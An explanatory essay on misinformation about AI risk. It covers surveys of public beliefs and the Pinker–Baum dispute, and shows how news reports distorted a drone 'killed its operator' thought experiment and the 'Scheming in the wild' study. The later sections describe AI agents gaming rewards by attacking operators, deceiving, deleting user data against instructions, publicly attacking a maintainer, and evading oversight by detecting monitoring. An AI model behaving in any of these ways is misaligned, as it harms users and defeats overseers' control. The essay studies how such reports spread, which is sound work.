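# Misinformation about AI Risk and Its Effect on Developers and Policymakers

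## What counts as misinformation about advanced AI

Misinformation about AI risk is inaccurate information about the dangers of artificial intelligence. It can understate or exaggerate those dangers. Companies decide what to build, and governments decide what to permit, based partly on what they believe about the technology, so errors in either direction can be harmful. The topic is harder to handle than misinformation about vaccines or elections because many of the disputed statements are about machines that do not yet exist.

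### Basic terms

Advanced AI means the most capable current systems and the more capable ones developers are trying to build. Several leading developers describe their goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. Seth Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, defines AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, unlike "narrow" AI, which works in a few. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, limit the term to systems that match or exceed human performance. A program that reasoned about many subjects, but less well than a person, would be AGI under Baum's definition but not under Schuett and colleagues'.

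Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all major respects. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a work on evaluating generative AI, describes the lines between AGI, superintelligence and artificial consciousness as fluid. Readers therefore have to check which of the three a claim is about.

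Misinformation is false or inaccurate information, whether or not anyone means to deceive, and disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive. Researchers define these terms in different ways. *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), by an expert committee of the US National Academies, cites a review of health research that found 75 different definitions of misinformation and related terms. The committee counts a claim as misinformation if it is inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time. It left intent out of its definition, reasoning that intent belongs to the person who passes a statement on and is very hard to establish once many people have repeated the statement.

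A claim is unsettled if informed people still dispute it and current evidence is not enough to resolve it. Many of the major questions about advanced AI are unsettled, including whether anyone will build a superintelligence and whether it would be dangerous.

### Why false beliefs could matter

*Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018) was the first extended study of the problem. Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues that developers who work from wrong ideas are more likely to build a superintelligence that causes a catastrophe. But a well-designed superintelligence could prevent other catastrophes, so a false belief that stops people from building one could also end in disaster. He adds that beliefs about superintelligence could prompt massive investment, restrictive regulation or even international conflict, and that people should have the best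 available understanding before they start any of these.

The second half of Baum's argument, that failing to build a beneficial superintelligence is a loss, holds only if somebody could have built one and made it safe. Whether anybody can do that is unsettled. The argument therefore gives reason to care about accuracy in both directions, but it does not show which error would be worse.

He lists the people whose beliefs matter in "approximate order of importance". Developers come first, which he illustrates with a dispute over safety testing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that a superintelligence could trick its testers into believing it safe, which he calls the treacherous turn. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks testing would be easier, because developers could test the system before it became superintelligent and would see its flaws while it was still too limited to hide them.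 Developers who are wrong about their own system will misjudge the risk of continuing. Next come the companies, universities and governments that fund or regulate developers, then prominent people, including AI researchers with other specialities, public intellectuals and celebrities, who reach the public and also talk privately with developers and would-be regulators. The lay public is last because most development took place in private companies, though citizens elect the governments that might regulate it and consumers buy the products.

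Baum declines to formally rank this list. He says the choice of whom to approach about an error depends on how good an opportunity a person has, which varies with circumstances. Someone who knows a funder well may achieve more by approaching that funder than by writing to a laboratory that never answers.

### The claim that nobody was building AGI

Baum's clearest case is a sentence by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. In *We're told to fear robots*, a 2018 Popular Science article adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker wrote, "As far as I know, there are no projects to build an AGI". His reasons were that such a project would be commercially dubious and that "the concept is barely coherent".

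Baum's survey, finished in November 2017, a few months before the article appeared, counted 45 active AGI projects in 30 countries. He had searched eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of conference proceedings, project websites and press articles. DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014 for £400 million, and OpenAI, then a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, both said openly that they were working on AGI. Another of the 45 projects was at Pinker's university. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the survey calls the number a lower bound, because the search relied on published information and could have missed projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the survey with better methods and put the number of projects active in 2017 at 70.

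Some of the entries are debatable. The Human Brain Project, one of the three largest, did not describe itself as working on AGI, and Baum included it because it aimed to simulate the human brain. But either DeepMind or OpenAI is enough to disprove the claim that there are no AGI projects.

Baum grants that "as far as I know" may well be true of Pinker but holds that the rest of the sentence is clearly false, which goes too far. Pinker's article argues against the concept on the grounds that intelligence is a collection of devices for particular problems, each of which needs its own knowledge, so it makes no sense to ask when a machine will pass the human level. Baum answers that AGI has a long intellectual history, a research journal and a professional society, but these only show that people study the concept, which could still be confused. The two men also seem to have had different things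 in mind, since Pinker was attacking the image of a machine with "God-like omniscience and omnipotence" and Baum means a system that can reason about many subjects. Doubts about the idea persist, and the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* treats the promise of AGI as central to companies' pitch to investors.

So the sentence contains one false claim, that there were no projects, and one unsettled claim, that their goal hardly makes sense. Its commercial judgement is harder to classify, because large sums had gone into AGI by 2018, but investment does not prove that a business will be profitable.

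### Whether consciousness matters to the danger

Baum is more cautious about another dispute. The philosopher John Searle holds that computers cannot be conscious, and therefore cannot, at least in a sense, be intelligent or have any motive to destroy humanity. His opponents reply that a machine's capacity to affect the world is what matters. An AI with no hostile motive might still harm people if they stood in the way of some other goal. Baum observes that somebody must be wrong but does not say who. He cites the philosopher of mind David Chalmers, who did not consider the matter entirely settled.

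Later writers still disagree about whether consciousness matters to AI risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that consciousness can't be measured and that safety doesn't depend on settling the question, because a completely unconscious system could pose risks if it can tell when humans are monitoring it and change its behaviour accordingly. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues that consciousness is important, because an AI with good reason to believe that it is not conscious would have less reason to resist shutdown for its own sake and could hardly conclude that its own welfare outweighs that of all humans. It concedes that alignment problems (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) would remain.

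These positions are partly compatible, because consciousness could be unnecessary for danger and still change how much danger there is. When Baum writes that consciousness either matters for superintelligence or does not, he conflates whether danger requires consciousness with whether consciousness affects the degree of danger. No current experiment or document answers either question.

He nonetheless counts the losing side of such disputes as misinformation, even though nobody yet knows which side that is, because the definition he uses includes anything people first present as true and later find to be false. This usage is consistent but of little help to a reader today, who can't tell which side of an open debate it applies to. The National Academies' definition avoids this problem with the phrase "at the time", which excludes unsettled claims.

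### Five kinds of claim

Claims about existing AI systems and projects are the easiest to check, provided they are dated. In 2018, Pinker's article called each AI system "an idiot savant" with little ability to handle problems it was not set up to solve. That was a fair description of the photo-captioning and game-playing programs he discussed, but it is a poor description of the general-purpose language models of 2026.

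A claim about what a study found can be checked against the study. Baum's survey covered seven attributes of each project, including its size, country and attention to safety, but not how close it was to success. Anyone who cited the survey as finding 45 organisations on the brink of AGI would be misreporting it, and would overstate the danger much as Pinker understated it. This example is invented because Baum's 2018 paper contains no clearly false overstatement of risk.

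Claims about what a law says can be checked against its text. Baum cites the false claim that President Obama's health care reform would have set up "death panels" to deny life-sustaining care to the elderly. Anyone could read the proposal to see whether it included such panels. Claims about how a court would apply a vague clause are closer to predictions.

Claims about what experts think are easy to confuse with claims about the world. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), a letter that the biologist Jerry Coyne published on his blog, Pinker says that "most AI researchers" dismiss the existential threat from AI. He points to a list of names and a survey in his book. Good surveys could show that he is wrong about what most researchers think, but they wouldn't settle whether the threat is real, since a majority can be mistaken. The list also needs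 interpreting, because it includes Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who worries about badly designed systems. Pinker defends including him by saying that Russell had also given reasons for optimism.

Forecasts are the hardest claims to classify as misinformation. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Pinker wrote that progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow" and that there would be plenty of time to learn from each step. The first claim described the record up to 2015, while the second was a comforting forecast with no date. *Measuring the Machine* quotes Browning and LeCun's prediction that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". Events could prove such a forecast wrong but could never confirm it. A forecast that names a date and a test is more useful because anyone can check it when the date arrives.

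### Whether "misinformation" is a label for opponents' views

Critics complain that people use the word "misinformation" to dismiss views they dislike. *Health misinformation*, a researchers' plan for studying the concept, acknowledges that some have used the term to further partisan agendas or discredit opponents. *Misleading Panic over Misinformation*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, finds little precision behind the scientific-sounding language. The National Academies add that consensus partly reflects power, since the bodies that establish it have more resources and larger platforms than dissenters do. They also recall that early in the COVID-19 pandemic the consensus held that the virus spread through surfaces, and later that it spread through the air. A definition based on consensus alone would at first have classed the airborne view as misinformation.

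*Liars know they are lying* defends misinformation research against the charge that misinformation is too hard to identify to warrant concern. The defence is strongest for deliberate deception, as the title suggests. It is weaker when both sides appear to believe what they say, which seems to be the case in the quarrel over Pinker's book. Baum moves from one false sentence to the claim that many of Pinker's remarks on superintelligence are clearly misinformed, and refers readers to a critique by Émile P. Torres (then Phil Torres), a writer on existential risk. Torres also called Pinker's position "denialism". Pinker objected that 97% of climate scientists accept climate change, whereas the AI threat is "completely hypothetical". Coyne thought Pinker and Torres simply held different opinions on AI. Baum was not a neutral party either, since Pinker's article names Baum's institute among those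 devoted to discovering new existential threats.

The objection is a reason to use the word sparingly. A claim should be called false only where a checkable record contradicts it, such as the text of a law, a published dataset, the study someone is citing, or a company's own account of its goals. By this rule, Pinker was wrong about the projects. His view that the existential threat is hypothetical and the view that superintelligence would kill everyone both remain in dispute. Some definitions rest on experts' judgement. One by Vraga and Bode, discussed in *Health misinformation*, relies on "the best available evidence from relevant experts at the time". Such definitions give less guidance on superintelligence, where experts disagree about so much, but a record of who is working on what can be checked even when experts disagree.

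The rule fails to exclude some bad information. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, discusses a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. Every word was accurate, but the headline implied that the vaccine had killed him, and there was no evidence of that at the time. The article became the most shared story on Facebook in the first quarter of 2021. It is fair to call such a headline misleading rather than false, provided the critic also says what it left out.

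### From claim to consequence

A false claim does harm only if someone makes it, it spreads, people believe it, someone makes a decision because of that belief, and the decision has harmful consequences. Each step needs its own evidence, and the research is weak on the step from belief to action. Adams et al. (2023), in *(Why) Is Misinformation a Problem?*, argue that researchers have not established a causal connection between beliefs that people form by agreeing with one another and aberrant behaviour. A national magazine published Pinker's claim, and Baum says that it conveys the false impression that AGI is a non-issue. But he offers no evidence that a developer, funder or official believed it, or decided anything differently as a result.

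## What the public believes about AI and its risks

Surveys can provide evidence on whether people believe a false claim, which is one of these steps, but they mostly cover the lay public, whom Baum ranked last. Pollsters test what people know about how AI works and ask how much harm they expect from it and what governments should do about it. Only the answers about how AI works can be judged right or wrong today. What AI will do to society over the next twenty years is unsettled, and a preference for strict regulation is not a factual claim, though it may depend on one.

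### How people think a chatbot works

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the pollster Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analysed their full public dataset. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots "write and answer questions with text", but only 28% chose the correct description of what a chatbot does when it responds to a prompt, "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned". Regular users did no better, at 27%. The most popular answer, at 45%, was "looking up the exact answer in a database". Another 21% thought the chatbot followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background wrote each reply.

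A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, which start out more or less random. During training, a program feeds the model passages from books, websites and articles, has it predict each next token, and adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability it gives the actual next token. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model predicts text well, which requires it to capture a good deal about grammar, style and facts. Developers then train it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, so that it responds like an assistant.

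If someone asks for the capital of Australia, the model might give "Canberra" a probability of 95% and "Sydney" 3% (these numbers are invented). The software picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the longer text through the model again, until the reply is complete. The model never looks up a stored answer that somebody has checked. The most likely continuation is usually true if the training text covered the subject often and consistently. When the training text hardly covered it, as with the publications of an obscure academic, the model still produces a plausible continuation, which may be made up, an error known as a hallucination.

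The survey's wrong answers are partly true. Many chatbots can search the web and add the pages they find to the text the model works from, and some of the 45% may have had this in mind. Even then, the model writes its reply token by token and can misreport the page. On a separate question about how AI learns to write, 39% correctly chose reading huge amounts of text, while 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. That answer exaggerates a real part of the later training.

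A third of respondents (33%) thought that programmers had written down rules for how to write. This error matters more for beliefs about danger because it makes control look easier than it is. Anyone who pictures a list of rules could reasonably expect a developer to find the rule behind a harmful behaviour and delete it. No such list exists, so developers mostly have to change a model's behaviour through more training and then test whether it worked. The poll did not ask whether people concluded that control is easy. Mishra worries more about the database answer, which he thinks may lead people to trust chatbots too much, but the poll doesn't establish that either.

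Many people seem to know that AI can make things up without knowing the term "hallucination". Mishra also reports that half the public does not know this, but that figure comes from a question about the term. Only 51% chose the right meaning of "hallucination", while 21% thought it meant that "the AI creates images in its mind" and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed the system. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,519 US adults in October 2025 about AI errors without using the term. About 74% agreed that "even when an AI gives a definitive answer, it might still be wrong", and only 5% disagreed. In the same survey, just 40% said they knew what people mean when they say that AI is hallucinating. Fewer people seem to know that a good prompt does not guarantee a true answer, since 18% agreed that with a well-written prompt AI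 will always tell the truth, and another 31% neither agreed nor disagreed.

Multiple-choice questions may overstate how well the public understands AI, because they supply words that people lack. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, based on interviews in the United States and India, found that people had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots produce language and fell back on "thinking" and "reading".

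### How much harm people expect

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults in June 2026 how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share was 37% in 2021. Nearly all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, when the share rose from 38% to 52%, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since, though Pew describes Americans as increasingly worried. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of US adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but it had been 40% in 2023.

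People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, so questions about AI's expected effects come closer to an estimate of risk than questions about concern do. In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. The rest expected equal good and harm or were unsure. The survey answers don't show how bad people expect the harm to be, so someone who expects more spam and someone who expects a catastrophe could give the same answer.

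Expectations also depend on the subject. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a pair of surveys of about 1,300 US adults each, found that 57% expected AI to be good for medical research and 16% expected it to be bad. The figures for personal privacy and data security were 6% and 69%. People are also less worried for themselves than for others. Eom and colleagues asked respondents to rate risk on a five-point scale that started at "not at all risky", and 49% chose one of the top two ratings for society, 35% for the average American and 24% for themselves. The last two figures are hard to reconcile because the respondents, taken together, represent the average American. Some of them either underrate their own risk or overrate everyone else's.

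Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, studied which dangers come to mind when people think about generative AI. In August 2025 they recruited 960 US participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios about an invented chatbot called Waso, many of them adapted from reported incidents. In one, a user asks for nut-free recipes to cook for a friend with a nut allergy. About half of the participants read only the set-up and described something that could go wrong. The others also read what did go wrong (Waso suggests a recipe with a cereal that contains nuts) and rated how likely that was. Both groups then described a possible consequence.

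Participants who had to think of the failure themselves mostly described poor output (27.8% of responses) or hallucination (26.7%). They rarely mentioned malicious use or how developers collect and use data, although both are common in public reports of incidents. Before seeing any scenario, participants explained their opinion of generative AI's impact, and 43% of those explanations were entirely positive. The most common concerns in the rest were job losses, environmental damage, and a loss of creativity or critical thinking. In response to the scenarios, participants described a wider range of harms, including physical injury and financial loss.

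The word "miss" in the title is a little too strong. Participants were asked for something that could go wrong and mostly imagined themselves as the user, so they may have known about malicious use without thinking to mention it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up may have discouraged such answers. Their participants were also unusually familiar with the technology, since 93% had used generative AI, whereas Pew found in February 2026 that 49% of US adults used chatbots. Because the scenarios dealt with failures of current chatbots, the study cannot show what people think about superintelligence.

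### The gap between experts and the public

AI experts expect more good from the technology than the public does. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, compares the two groups. According to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, 73% of experts expected a positive effect on jobs, against 23% of the public. The figures were 84% and 44% for medical care, and 69% and 21% for the economy. *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) attributes the comparison to a 2024 Pew survey of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. Rossi gives the gap on jobs as 30 points, but 73% and 23% are 50 points apart. He adds that the gaps are narrow on trust and social cohesion, where neither group is optimistic.

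The report came out in April 2026, so these figures can seem newer than they are. The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap between AI insiders and everyone else* (2026) presents the gap as growing, which a single survey from 2024 could not show. The daily.dev summary also compares the 56% of experts who expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years with the 10% of Americans who were more excited than concerned, although these figures come from different questions. A fairer comparison for the 56% is the 16% of the public who told Pew in 2026 that they expected a positive effect on society. The gap is still 40 points, though the two figures are two years apart.

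This gap is not a good measure of public ignorance. Experts know more about the systems, but the effect on jobs also depends on employers, laws and the wider economy, in which an AI researcher may have no special training. People who expect a technology to do good may also be more likely to work on it. And experts who are optimistic about jobs or medicine may still worry about extinction, which expert surveys and forecasts address separately.

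### How the question and the sponsor change the result

A poll published in March 2026 by Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, found far more excitement about AI than Pew's June poll did. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that 40% of Fathom's respondents were excited about AI, 23% were concerned and 35% felt both. Pew's figures were 9%, 52% and 37%. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in three months, especially as Pew's results were almost the same a year earlier.

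Pew's question is about the *increased* use of AI in *daily life*, which may make people think of AI spreading into places where they did not ask for it. The samples may also have differed. Nearly two-thirds of Fathom's respondents used AI at least weekly, while only about half of Pew's used chatbots at all, though "AI" covers more than chatbots. We cannot tell from the published shares how much each difference contributed. The sponsor's interests do not obviously explain the result, since a group that promotes AI governance might welcome more concern.

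Poll results on extinction depend even more on the question asked. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, 70% of US voters agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a Bryson Gillette poll of 2,000 US adults and was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In that poll, 66% said that potential human extinction was a good reason not to develop "superhuman AI", meaning AI that far exceeds the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks.

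Neither figure measures how likely respondents think extinction is. A voter who put the chance at one in a thousand could agree with both statements, because the outcome would be so bad. The 2025 respondents had also just read in the poll's introduction that many AI researchers believe superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that critics warn of extreme risks. It mentioned enormous benefits too, and 67% went on to say that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop the technology. Many people evidently accept whichever reason they are given. The poll shows that most Americans take extinction seriously as an argument once somebody raises it, but it doesn't show that most expect it to happen.

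The detail in a question can change people's answers as much as its tone. Li and colleagues presented failures and harms in concrete scenarios, and participants thought most of them were likely. In an earlier study by Tolsdorf and colleagues, which asked about risks without scenarios, people rated most of them unlikely. Li and colleagues suggest that concrete scenarios make a risk easier to relate to. That may make judgements more realistic, but a vivid story can also make a rare event seem common, and comparing the two studies cannot show which happened.

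### What people want governments to do

In polls with differently worded questions, most Americans favor more regulation of AI. In Annenberg's survey of June and July 2026, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported in May that 77% of registered voters in a Fox News poll considered federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. Yet 67% told Pew in February that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

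Question wording strongly affects how far the parties seem to disagree. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* describes an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters in which 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said the industry needs guardrails to remain safe. When Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, 80% of Democrats said yes, compared with 58% of Republicans. Both results may be accurate, because a person can want guardrails and think the existing ones are enough. An advocate who quotes only the first result makes the parties look closer than they are on whether to pass new laws.

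Some answers conflict with one another. In the Bryson Gillette poll, 52% of people who worked in AI supported unrestricted development, but even more of them supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. Among all respondents, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. Percentages like these are weak evidence of what people would choose if their choice required giving something up.

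Policy preferences can also change while expectations of harm stay about the same. Between Annenberg's two surveys, about four months apart, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's area rose from 49% to 61%. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. Most respondents took part in both surveys. Their growing opposition to data centres probably did not come from a new estimate of AI's overall danger.

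### Whether people who know more worry more

The relationship between knowledge of AI and concern about its risks depends on how knowledge is measured. Bryson Gillette's poll included a 16-item test of respondents' knowledge of what AI can already do. High scorers were much more likely than low scorers to see extinction as a good reason not to build superhuman AI. But people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were among the most open to unrestricted development, as were daily users. In Annenberg's survey, heavy users of AI were less pessimistic than people who had not used it in the past month. Eom and colleagues found that education made no difference.

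| Survey | Measure of familiarity | Opinion | Least familiar | Most familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | Score on a test of AI's capabilities | Extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 48% | 79% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Use of AI in the past month | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 54% | 29% |
| Eom and colleagues | Formal education | AI is risky for society (top two of five answers) | 48% | 48% |

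Li and colleagues cite an earlier study of ChatGPT by Lee and colleagues that found the same split between knowledge and use. People who knew more about the chatbot saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits.

None of this shows that learning about AI makes people worry. The result comes partly from the Bryson Gillette test itself, which counts it as correct to say that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who follow warnings about AI are more likely to know these things, and they may have been worried before they learned them. High scorers were also older, richer and more likely to have been to college (53% against 22% of low scorers). They may have had more definite opinions, since they were also more likely to call curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI (91% against 68%). That cannot be the whole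 explanation, because the two groups hardly differed on several other benefits, such as ending ageing and death.

The link between chatbot use and attitudes to AI could also run in either direction. Using a chatbot may reassure people, but people who dislike AI may avoid using one. One non-user in Li and colleagues' study objected that generative AI was built on the theft of intellectual property, which seems more like a reason for avoiding AI than a result of not using it. In Annenberg's survey, heavy users and non-users had almost exactly the same expectations about some risks, with 57% of heavy users expecting harm to jobs and 69% expecting harm to privacy.

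Age differences further weaken the claim that familiarity with AI makes people less worried about it. Young Americans use chatbots more than their elders, yet in Pew's February survey 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, against 37% of those aged 50 and over. CBS News (2026) found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to foresee job losses and suggested that familiarity might be the reason, but Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found Generation Z the most pessimistic about jobs. Separating the effect of knowledge from the effects of age, education and prior attitudes would require teaching a randomly chosen group about AI and comparing them with a group that was not taught.

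## How news reports change what a study or incident showed

Few people read technical reports about AI systems. Most learn about them from a news article, or from a headline or social media post about the article. As a finding passes from report to press release to headline to post, each retelling can omit the test conditions, the total from which the reported cases were drawn, the authors' doubts, or whether the events were simulated or real.

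Some of these changes can happen within a single article. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* covered a British evaluation of AI agents, which are AI models that can take actions such as running code or sending messages. The title in the web page's data mentions the tests, but the headline above the article, "AI agents went 'rogue' again—this time with a heap of deception", does not.

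An accurate headline can also leave out how small the sample was. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported on tests of five models, all on cybersecurity tasks. "Every" is correct, but readers may assume that more than five models were tested. The headline also counts models, not attempts, so a model that cheated once in a hundred attempts would count the same as one that always cheated.

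### The drone that "killed" its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit on the future of air combat in London in May 2023. The Society published highlights of the event, and Willison (2023), a software developer, quoted a passage from them on his blog on 1 June. The passage described "one simulated test" in which an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy missile sites, while a human gave the final yes or no to each strike. According to the passage, the AI had been trained to prefer destroying the sites. It treated refusals as interference with its mission and "attacked the operator in the simulation".

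Invented numbers can illustrate the reasoning behind the story. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys and nothing for obeying orders. If the operator forbids three strikes out of ten, an obedient drone earns 70 points, while a drone that gets rid of the operator can earn 100. Training that counts only points would favour getting rid of the operator. Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator* quoted a further part of Hamilton's story, in which the drone destroys the communication tower that the operator uses to stop it.

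Some headlines didn't mention the simulation. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* had the subtitle "AI drone attacks operator to achieve mission". Hamilton later told the Society that he "mis-spoke". He said the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, and that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated. Daily Kos put the whole correction at the top of its article but kept the headline, *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* ("frags" is military slang for killing one's own officer). Willison also added a correction.

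Nobody had died, and there had been no simulation. The Society's summary wrongly said there had been one, so a reporter who checked a story against it would have kept the word "simulation". Only Hamilton or the Air Force could have revealed the error.

Hamilton still called the outcome "plausible", and the correction does not refute that. A real simulation would have given some evidence of whether a trained system behaves this way. But the correction established that he had described a thought experiment, which can only show that such a failure is conceivable.

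### Nearly 700 reports of "scheming"

In March 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a research organisation in London, released *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study of AI systems that appeared to deceive or disobey people. The study defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what developers or users intend. It also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which had to be either covert or in pursuit of a misaligned goal but not necessarily both, so an agent that openly deleted files against orders could count.

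The researchers searched X for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. The search found 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A cheap language model, instructed to keep borderline posts, cut these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model from Anthropic, then scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9 for the strength of their evidence. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more. After the researchers merged posts about the same event, 698 incidents remained.

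Of these, 516 (74%) scored 5, the lowest passing score. A 5 meant that scheming-related behaviour was a better explanation than an ordinary error, but that the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the post's credibility was in some doubt. No incident scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that case, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him.

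To check the method, two human reviewers scored 52 posts. Their scores agreed with each other at 0.70, and Opus's scores agreed with their combined score at 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. So the model seems to score such posts much as experts do. But the reviewers were judging the same screenshots, so this agreement doesn't establish that the events happened as the posters described them.

The count of 698 "unique" incidents is also approximate. The researchers split one group of posts about Replit, a coding tool, into five incidents. In their appendix, they describe one of the five as a later report of a database deletion already on the list, and another as a follow-up to an earlier report of an erased codebase. A few duplicates make little difference to a total this large.

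The paper discusses most of the study's weaknesses openly. It says that the more severe harms, such as deleted databases, could result from misunderstood instructions. But the abstract is less precise than the rest of the paper. It refers to the 183,420 posts as "transcripts" and identifies "698 real-world scheming-related incidents" in them, without the glossary's caveat that the reports "may or may not be credible".

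The press release dropped more of the context. SoylentNews' *Centre for Long-Term Resilience finds a 5x increase in scheming-related AI incidents* quotes a long passage from it. The passage says that credible incidents increased 4.9-fold and that the surge coincided with the release of more capable models, but that the researchers detected no catastrophic scheming. It omits the paper's other explanations for the surge, including wider use of agents and changes in what people choose to report.

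News outlets then added errors. NDTV's *Increasing Number Of AI Chatbots Engaging In Scheming And Deceptive Behaviour* credited the research to the UK AI Security Institute, which had only funded it, although the article named the Centre further down. NDTV also wrote that the agent in the matplotlib case had tried to shame "its human controller". The maintainer did not control the agent, and an agent turning on its own operator would be a different and more alarming incident. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* gave the number of transcripts as "over 18,000", a tenth of the real figure. That error makes incidents appear in about 4% of the posts instead of 0.4%. Neither percentage measures how often AI systems misbehave, because the posts had been selected for alarming content.

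The OECD's AI incident monitor logged news of the study as an AI incident. The entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), is AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. Anyone who counted the monitor's entries would count a report about incidents as another incident.

In December 2025 an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes posted screenshots in which Google's Gemini model mocked a rival AI's work, and described them as showing jealousy and "a full-on revenge plan". Shaffer Shane and colleagues included the case but noted, as the post had not, that the user seemed to have prompted the mocking tone. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, embedded the original post and compared Gemini to "a jealous partner", but left out the researchers' note about the prompt.

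### Why five times as many reports need not mean five times the rate

Common Dreams also told readers that chatbots were scheming "nearly five times as often as they did in October". The study found 65 incidents in its first month and 319 in its last, so the number of credible reports rose nearly fivefold. Calculating how often AI systems scheme would also require the total number of times they could have done so, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method cannot provide.

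The invented numbers below show how reports can increase fivefold while the rate stays the same.

| Invented example | October | March |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that people give to AI agents | 1,000,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Tasks in which the agent deceives or disobeys | 100 | 250 |
| Share of those cases that users post on X | 20% | 40% |
| Posts | 20 | 100 |

Posts about agent failures can increase fivefold from one month to another even if the agent misbehaves in one task out of 10,000 in both, because people use agents more and are more likely to post about a failure. If agent use instead stayed level and users became tired of posting about failures, a fivefold increase in posts would mean the true rate of misbehavior had risen more than fivefold.

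Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the increase with the number of posts that passed the first filter, which grew 1.7-fold, and the number that mentioned AI with a negative reaction, which grew 1.3-fold. General complaints about AI are therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase. The comparison doesn't rule out growing use of agents as a cause, and several new agent tools came out during the study, including OpenClaw in November 2025. Of the 895 high-scoring posts, 112 were about a single OpenClaw agent that deleted someone's emails. The researchers counted that event once, but its publicity may have encouraged other users to share their own stories.

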